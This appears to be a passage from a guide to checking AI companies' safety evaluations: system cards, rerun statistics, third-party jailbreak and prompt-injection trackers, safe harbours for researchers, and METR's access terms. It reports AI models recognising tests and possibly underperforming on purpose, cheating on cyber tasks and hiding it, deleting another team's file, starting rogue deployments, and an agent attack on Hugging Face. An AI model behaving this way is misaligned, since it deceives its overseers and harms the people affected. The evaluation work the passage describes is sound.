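- predicting whether the shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will package its contents
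- predicting the function of a protein called SHP2
- a screen for whether coronaviruses can enter cells through the ACE2 receptor
- a test on the joint evolution of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and plasmids, which are small rings of DNA.

OpenAI probably didn't drop the two tests to avoid increasingly embarrassing results, since the June scores on both were far below its thresholds and supported its conclusion. It also had good reasons to distrust both tests. But nobody can use the new tests to tell whether GPT-Rosalind-6 improved on its predecessor unless OpenAI also ran them on the older model.

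The October addendum has new headings for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and no longer has one for Labwork Bench. In June, OpenAI wrote that the model's cyber abilities were at or below GPT-5.5's, but gave no figures. For AI self-improvement, it relied on its assessment of GPT-5.5. A reader should check whether the new sections report new test results or again refer to an older model.

New tests can also be too small or too exploratory to support a conclusion. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in the GPT-6.2 card in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model can't have memorised unpublished results, but with only 21, a few lucky predictions could change the score noticeably.

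When a newer model gets a lower score, readers should look for an explanation before concluding that it is less capable. Mowshowitz noticed that scores on the tests for High biological ability fell slightly between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. He worries that the newer model may recognise tests and deliberately underperform. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests, but this does not show that it held back in biology. Refusals or a change in test conditions could also have lowered OpenAI's scores. SecureBio's scores for the virology test, by contrast, rose from 57.8% to about 61%.

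OpenAI reported that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign of losing ground, because he expects the challenge to grow and tests to become more misleading as models improve. On that view, even a rising score would not be very reassuring, since the model might only have become better at recognising tests. This is a reasonable worry about behaviour tests in general, but readers can't tell from the scores whether it is correct.

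### What earlier readers found

Luca Righetti, who later co-wrote STREAM, criticised companies in 2024 for leaving out human scores. STREAM cites his work for the point that companies often omitted this comparison even where it was highly relevant. OpenAI's September 2024 card for o1-preview was a clear example. OpenAI was still developing a hands-on laboratory study when it released the model, and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. The model did at least as well as experts on ProtocolQA, but OpenAI did not make this clear. OpenAI gave no human score for the second test, which covered practical know-how. On the third, the model did worse than experts, but it did not have the same tools as they did.

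Reporting has improved since then, though unevenly. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026 and reported that they exceeded all its human expert scores on tests with fixed questions. OpenAI then published the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card with no human scores for any of the six biology tests. Its later GPT-6 Astra card gave expert scores for the virology test.

According to McCaslin and colleagues, Bowen and colleagues objected in 2025 that some companies reported results only for models with safeguards on. A model tested that way can look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 partly addresses this problem by stating that OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the whole assessment. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published scores with refusals counted both ways. Readers of the GPT-Rosalind-5.5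 card again have to guess whether safeguards affected the results.

Sometimes the results in a system card come from a different version of the model than the one released. Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* argued that the data in OpenAI's o1 card came from neither the version released in December 2024 nor the stronger o1 pro. He also thought o1's scores on many tests for dangerous abilities were too low to take seriously. OpenAI has since begun to include more powerful versions in its cards. In 2025 it tested the Pro version of GPT-5 for biological risks, partly because extra computing power can raise scores and the standard version was already near the High level. The GPT-5.5 Pro column in the GPT-Rosalind card serves a similar purpose.

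The broadest criticism is that the results do not support the conclusions. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He found that the companies usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, were evidence of safety, especially for biological and cyber threats. He also thought they put too little effort into elicitation and shared too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered.

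The o3 card illustrates his point. OpenAI reported four biology tests. It described one as close to saturation, and o3 matched or beat the experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It did not say what result would have changed that conclusion.

OpenAI has since removed much of that problem by treating its leading models as High in biology. The GPT-6.2 card also groups its biology tests by whether they inform the High or Critical decision, which makes the argument easier to follow. The same criticism now applies to the Critical level, where readers have to ask why strong results still fall short of it.

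Free Systems' *Model Cards* website condenses the system cards of 28 models from nine developers into trading cards, so that visitors can compare models across companies and generations more quickly and look for gaps in reporting. It covers nine OpenAI models, from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and seven from Anthropic, but only two from Google DeepMind and one from xAI. It is therefore much better for tracing changes in OpenAI's tests than in xAI's. It does not include GPT-6.2 or specialised models such as GPT-Rosalind. A trading card has no room for a full protocol, so the site is most useful for choosing which system cards to read.

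### Errors that reading cannot find

Reading a report can expose a missing baseline, a threshold that a model could pass by guessing, or a sentence that contradicts a table. It can't reveal that a plausible number is wrong, as with the scores from OpenAI's misconfigured health test. An invented ProtocolQA score would pass the arithmetic check above if it matched a whole number of right answers out of 324.

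A reader also has no good way to find a test that the company never mentioned. Labwork Bench no longer has a heading, which a reader can notice because the June card had one. But if OpenAI had also run ProtocolQA with five attempts per question, got a much higher score and left that result out, the June card would look the same.

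## Rerunning the tests from outside

Rerunning a test is the most direct way to catch a score that is plausible but wrong. Outsiders who do this often get a different score from the company's, and much of their work is finding out why.

### The procedure

1. Get the questions or scenarios, the grading instructions and the testing software. Someone who has to write replacements for private questions is running a new test and should say so.
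2. Match the dated model version, prompts, tools, time limits, number of attempts and safeguards. List every mismatch before starting, when it can't yet look like an excuse.
3. Choose the number of runs in advance, along with the size of gap that will count as a disagreement. Someone who keeps running the test until a gap appears will find one far too often.
4. Compare the results question by question if the company has published its logs, and by totals if it hasn't.
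5. Explain any difference by changing one thing at a time. Start by grading both sets of transcripts with the same grader, which is cheap. Then swap the prompts, the tools and finally the model version.

It also helps to show the company the result before publishing it, because its staff may recognise the cause at once.

### Twelve bad runs or 24

Suppose a company reports that its model behaved badly in 12 of 200 runs, or 6%. An outsider repeats the test and finds bad behaviour in 24 of 200, or 12%. Luck affects both figures, so the standard error of the gap combines the two:

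√(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The six-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors. If the model were equally likely to misbehave in both tests, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, or slightly over 5% by a more cautious calculation. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from 0.4 to 11.6 points.

So something probably differed between the two tests. The result doesn't show that the company lied or that 12% is the right figure, because the outsider's grader might count harmless behaviour as bad, or the company might have updated the model. The result also doesn't show that the true rate is double the published one, since the interval includes gaps of less than a percentage point.

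If each side had done only 50 runs, the same rates would mean three bad runs against six. The standard error would double to 5.7 points, and the gap would be only 1.05 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about 29% of the time, so the outsider couldn't claim to have found a discrepancy. The company couldn't treat the rerun as confirmation either, because the interval would run from 5 points below its rate to 17 points above it.

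For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 6% and 12%, the company and the outside researchers each need about 350 runs. For rarer behaviour they need many more, such as about 2,900 each to tell 0.8% from 1.6% with the same reliability. Outsiders can't make up for a company's small sample by doing more runs themselves. If the company did 200 runs, its 6% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, which outside runs don't reduce.

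These calculations treat every run as independent, but companies often repeat a few scenarios many times, and two or three of them may produce most of the bad behaviour. The calculations are still safe if the outsider uses the same scenarios. If the outsider writes new ones, the calculations understate the role of luck, because the choice of scenarios alone can create a gap. Anyone who reruns 20 tests should expect about one of them to be off by at least two standard errors by chance.

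### Two mismatches from 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no other model had managed more than about 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, ran it on the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, treated the lower result as a reason to examine companies' benchmark claims closely.

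Chance can't explain the 15-point gap. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI used a set of 180 problems and Epoch AI used a later set of 290. With sets of those sizes, the gap is about four standard errors.

The main causes seem to have been a different model and different settings. OpenAI's research chief had said in December that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do far more calculation per problem. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that OpenAI replied that it had tuned the released o3 for speed. The two sets of problems may also have differed in difficulty. There was no sign of an error, and OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that was close to Epoch AI's. But OpenAI never released the December version, so outsiders couldn't work out how much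 of the gap each cause explained.

Epoch AI was only partly independent of OpenAI, which paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems. Epoch AI admitted that it had not explained this relationship clearly enough. People had reason to suspect that it would favor OpenAI, which makes the much lower score Epoch AI reported more convincing.

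FrontierMath has since grown to 338 problems, of which 12 are public. Epoch AI recommends looking at the logs for the public problems to see how it runs the test. This lets outsiders check the setup, though they can't repeat the whole test.

In the second case, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That rating put Maverick in second place. But Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", and people who downloaded the public model noticed that it wrote quite differently. LMArena then added the public version, which ranked around 32nd.

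The discrepancy here arose because LMArena had rated a different model from the one Meta released. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry to please human voters, and tightened its rules. Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, but a reader could easily have assumed that the rating belonged to the released model. Neither o3's mathematics score nor Llama 4's rating was a safety result, but the same thing could happen with one, and voters would be less likely to notice if a company had tested an unusually well-behaved version.

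### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Each company used its own tests, and each relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models for the other's testing. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to preserve themselves or undermine oversight. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts and scheming.

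Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released without a system card, behaved worse than the more capable o3.

OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts, so they rarely gave false answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong. Anyone who counted only false answers would have missed the refusals, and a company that cares more about helpfulness might rank o3 and o4-mini above the Claude models.

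These were new tests of existing models rather than reruns, so there were no earlier scores to confirm or contradict. OpenAI said the comparison was not exact, partly because each company knew its own models much better. A rival has the skill and motive to find problems, but it also has a reason to soften its criticism if its own models will be tested next.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan tests models from many developers and publishes the results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened on December 1, 2026, has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. The table shows three of its results for recent models. The first two columns of figures give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, and the last gives the share of runs in which the model cheated on an ordinary task.

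| Model | Chemical weapons jailbreaks | Biological weapons jailbreaks | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Scores ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a gap too wide to be luck. The order among the lowest scores is much less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Astra's score is just below that range, but it also has a margin of error.

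To compare these figures with a company's own, a reader first needs to know how many attempts the attacker was allowed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Against the same model, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts, and 63% within 100.

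No simple formula converts the success rate for one attempt into the rate for 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that attacks worked quickly on some targets and almost never on others. In a separate test of GPT-5.2 by the security firm Promptfoo, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's own card had no equivalent figure.

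The tracker and a company's card can be compared most closely on prompt injection. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 used a Gray Swan benchmark and reported that attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The tracker's injection test also allows 15 attempts, and attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. But the tracker now uses version 2.0 of its benchmark, so readers should check the version before comparing its scores with those in Anthropic's card. Even identical scores would be weaker confirmation than they seemed, because Gray Swan designed the test in both cases.

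OpenAI's figures come from its own test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time on average. That is nearly twice the rate for Opus 5, but the two companies used different attacks and setups, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the models. In a comparison of cards from earlier in 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for one, ten and 100 attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Later in the year, Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's injection test.

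When SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to help evade DNA suppliers' checks, the model refused every request with its full safeguards on. Gray Swan's attackers got past the model's biological safeguards in 2.9% of attempts. These results don't conflict, because Gray Swan used jailbreaks it had collected in public competitions. An attacker who keeps trying at 2.9% odds and learns from each failure is a more realistic threat than one who gives up after the first refusal.

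Gray Swan has ties to companies it tests. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a paper on one of Gray Swan's public competitions. These ties don't show that the scores are wrong, and Nvidia's model did very badly on prompt injection despite the partnership. But the test questions are private, so repeating Gray Swan's work is no easier for outsiders than repeating OpenAI's.

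### Obstacles

Private questions are the first difficulty. An outsider can ask the test's owner to run it, but must then trust the owner.

Outside researchers may also be unable to get access to the model. The public never had access to the version of o3 that got the 25% score. Companies restrict other models, such as Claude Mythos, to approved organisations, and retire older ones when successors arrive. Models that anyone can download are much easier to retest, because an outsider can keep the exact weights for as long as they need.

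Filters on public products make tests of dangerous abilities especially hard to repeat. SecureBio could measure GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge of virology because OpenAI had switched off its biology filters. An ordinary customer who asked the same questions would mostly learn how good the filters were. It can also be unclear whether a refusal came from a filter on the question, the model itself or the website around it, as *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out. Outsiders can therefore repeat tests of safeguards and ordinary behaviour more easily than tests of what a model could do without safeguards.

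Cost matters most for agent tasks and rare behaviour. If one run costs $20 in computing, the 350 runs needed to tell a 6% rate from a 12% rate would cost $7,000, and the 2,900 needed to tell 0.8% from 1.6% would cost $58,000. Somebody also has to read the transcripts, or at least check the grading.

Finally, the company may forbid the research. Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited outsiders from investigating most of the sensitive flaws in their models. A researcher who tries to get weapon instructions from a model looks much like an attacker, and a company that detects the attempt may close the account. Companies had already suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. One was Reid Southen, an artist who had been testing the image generator Midjourney and helped write the proposal.

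Losing an account can end a researcher's other projects too, so the threat discourages much more than the forbidden test. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder attacks than the ones they thought important, or who shared serious findings only with close contacts, which makes those findings hard for others to repeat.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for this testing. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

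Attackers could claim to be researchers. The legal promise protects only people who follow the rules, and a court could examine afterwards whether they did. The technical promise is harder to limit this way, because a company has to decide about an account while the suspicious requests are arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers' accounts. Alternatively, a company could keep its usual controls and give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The first option would be more useful for a long rerun, since an appeal might take weeks and the model could change in the meantime.

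Existing protection for security researchers doesn't fully cover outsiders who rerun AI safety tests. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a test for flattery or deception may not count as security research. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

A safe harbour protects the researcher but doesn't get the flaw fixed. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 researchers to deal with this. Outsiders would report each flaw on a standard form that gives the system, the time, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and how often the bad output appears. The frequency would let a company tell a behaviour that occurs in 24 of 200 runs from one that somebody saw once.

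Many flaws affect several companies' models, yet researchers often tell only one company or nobody. The proposal therefore includes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who needs it and publish it after a delay. This would especially help with jailbreaks, because one that a company has fixed may still work on a rival's model. The center would need strong security, since its files would include attacks that still work.

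In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered bounties of up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that gets past a model's biology safeguards on a range of questions. But a bounty lets the company choose which flaws it pays to hear about, and OpenAI made participants sign a confidentiality agreement. Longpre and Appel note that bounties often cover only security, and want them to cover safety and trustworthiness too.

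The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the 2024 proposal. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for running tests or publishing their findings. The evaluators must follow conditions such as not misusing user data and not endangering public safety. This protects evaluators the company has accepted, but someone with an ordinary account may still be at risk.

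Staff from Google and Microsoft worked on the 2025 proposal, though that doesn't commit their employers to anything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't appear among the 24 organisations whose members helped write it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have instead been expanding their work with evaluators they choose. Longpre and Appel call evaluators under contract "second-party", to distinguish them from people with no agreement with the company. Although second-party evaluators usually see more, the company can decide who they are. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's version of this arrangement will lead to meaningful oversight.

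### When both runs are wrong

A rerun repeats any flaw in the test along with the score.

The most worrying flaw is that a model may recognise the test. Suppose the model in the earlier example recognises 160 of its 200 runs as tests and behaves well in all of them. It misbehaves in 30% of the other 40, which gives 12 bad runs, or 6% of the total. An outsider who uses the same scenarios will also find about 12, so both sides will accept the 6% figure. But the model will misbehave 30% of the time with real users, because their requests show no signs of a test.

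Models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from both. In random pairs of one test transcript and one real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra may well do better.

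Recognising a test matters because it sometimes changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals connected with such suspicions, the model misbehaved more often. Outsiders can't run that experiment on a closed model. They can count the transcripts in which a model mentions a test, but they will miss the cases in which it recognises the test without saying so.

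Cheating can distort a rerun in the opposite direction, by making a model look more capable than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) puts the cheating rates between 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for published solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the testing software for answers. Reading their written-out reasoning didn't reveal every case. The institute checks transcripts by hand before it publishes scores.

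Cheating can raise scores substantially when nobody checks for it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study in which the security firm Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. If a company published the first figure, an outsider who reran the test without checking for cheating could get the same result, and both would overstate the models' ability by more than half.

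Earlier audits found far less cheating, partly because they counted it differently. NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of all its logs from one cybersecurity test, including those where the model failed. Kouremetis's headline figure of 37.1% is a share of passes only. As a share of all runs, it is about 15%, still roughly 50 times NIST's rate. Differences in models and tasks may explain some of the gap, and NIST warns that its transcript-reading tool could have missed cases.

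Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after some of the warnings. Changing the wording of the instructions can therefore change a score substantially, even if every question stays the same.

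Outside researchers who want to do more than repeat the company's result should run two kinds of test. In the first, they copy the published test exactly to check whether they get the same score. In the second, they look for the same behaviour in new scenarios modelled on ordinary work, without the neat instructions and obvious temptations that let a model recognise a test. If the model behaves badly in 6% of runs of the exact copy and 20% of runs of the new scenarios, the company may have reported its test accurately but badly underestimated how common the behaviour is.

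## Checking with access inside the company

An evaluator working inside an AI company can read the company's own test logs, question the people who ran the tests and study models that the public can't use. Everyone else depends on what the company lets the evaluator see and publish. METR published at least 13 assessments and reviews of AI companies between March and November 2026, and the companies' powers over this work varied widely.

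### Access, money, editing and redactions

An evaluator can't find much that the company doesn't show it. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mostly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had 10 business days to test the model. This access is probably enough to notice a big jump in ability, but an evaluator that relies on a company's answers will rarely discover a problem it didn't think to ask about. The company also often sets the scope of the evaluation, and the conclusions apply only within that scope.

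METR's standard policy is to take no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. In August, it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. No AI company could ruin METR by cancelling a contract, but a company could stop giving it access.

A company may have only the right to comment on the evaluators' draft. A right of redaction also lets it remove confidential facts, a right to edit lets it soften the wording as well, and a veto lets it block publication. Suppose evaluators review ten safety reports and find four of them badly supported. If the companies veto three of the four critical reviews, the public will see seven reviews, six of them favourable. Every published review is honest, but the vetoes have raised the share of favourable ones from 60% to 86%.

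Readers also need to know whether the company used its powers and whether any conclusion depends on what it removed, so the evaluator must have the right to tell them.

### METR's terms in 2026

The table compares five engagements. The entry for the October review draws on the disclosures by Jurkovic and colleagues.

| Engagement | What METR had to work with | The company's power over the text | What METR disclosed about redactions or edits |
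|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning; nonpublic information on how staff used and monitored AI | Redact its own information, or leave silently before approving any of it; no right to approve the public report | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Hugging Face investigation, published in August | Six days at OpenAI; about 1,300 transcripts | Redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms | Whether OpenAI had removed anything important |
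| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Information from Anthropic; 10 business days of testing | Review and edit the text, which METR then signed off | That Anthropic could edit |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, October | The section under review | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Both powers, and that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| Assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, November | More than 11 weeks of access; about 15 interviews; internal data | Redact any nonpublic information | That Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, with a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss |

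The pilot examined "rogue deployments", which are groups of AI agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with each on which nonpublic facts it could use. It then wrote a public report that no company had the right to approve.

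This was a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, as METR said, but letting companies leave silently was still a large concession. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth saw its private results and left. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Most careful writers would cut such claims, but METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected these decisions.

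The terms did not improve steadily over the year. METR published the pilot report without needing anyone's approval, but months later Anthropic held a veto over the October review. Anthropic could also edit METR's summaries on Claude Opus 5.5 in September and on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The editing has an innocent explanation, since the summaries appear in Anthropic's own system cards, but they are best read as statements that both organisations accepted.

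Readers can easily read too much into these checks. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited METR's testing as consistent with its own assessment of how the models affected the pace of research, which is a much weaker claim than saying METR had verified that assessment. Three weeks later, in the Opus 5.5 summary, METR (2026) cautioned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also had not assessed the model's alignment.

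METR was far more critical when it could publish a full review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and said its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which an outsider with only the published summary would have been unlikely to notice.

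METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the original evidence alone. METR published its original review alongside one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the criticism had changed. METR noted in the updated version that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave so much of the nonpublic evidence out of the report.

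### What Anthropic removed from the November assessment

In its most ambitious assessment of the year, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, models may become dangerous faster than a company can test them and improve its safeguards.

METR put the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff on the assessment, which began on August 12 and ended on October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Their work is closest to level 2 on the audit scale that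 Brundage and colleagues proposed.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The published part of METR's argument uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

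That estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the figure may have dropped because Anthropic's older scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated, and progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work.

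In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a steady pace with a single jump when Mythos arrived. He thinks Anthropic's internal models make that reading untenable. He also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its members probably weren't hoping to find it.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The 80% figure and the lack of an obvious bottleneck matter most for judging what comes next, but they are also the hardest to check from outside. A notice at the top of the report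 discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

According to METR, Anthropic wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. This reason is plausible, because a rival that knew where Anthropic's research had sped up and where it was stuck could copy the successes and avoid the dead ends. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Another expert could have studied the same evidence and reached a different conclusion, so withholding it deprives readers of more than withholding a simple score would.

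METR was open about these limits. It described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped it midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question. The cancellation shows that Anthropic could drop a question after the work had begun, but not that it had something to hide.

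### The public and private versions of a risk report

METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic claimed a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

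METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative for readers than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement may well have been true. If the overall pace had doubled and AI had caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. But Anthropic's estimate was uncertain and very close to a threshold, and the company told the public only which side it thought it was on.

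The difference matters because Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In November, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Protecting trade secrets doesn't explain the public wording, since Anthropic could have written "close to two, and possibly above it" without revealing anything about its methods.

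Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, has since asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment, in a letter dated November 27. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White gave the same reason as before, that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

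Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. His argument is stronger. Fear of helping competitors is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from a committee that keeps it confidential. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, though White's letter doesn't mention that. In the US, Mowshowitz has endorsed a suggestion by the writer Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would take the decision away from the company.

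### The Hugging Face investigation

In August METR published a study of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face the month before. The study is a good test of how open an evaluator can be about its own work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the research with a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

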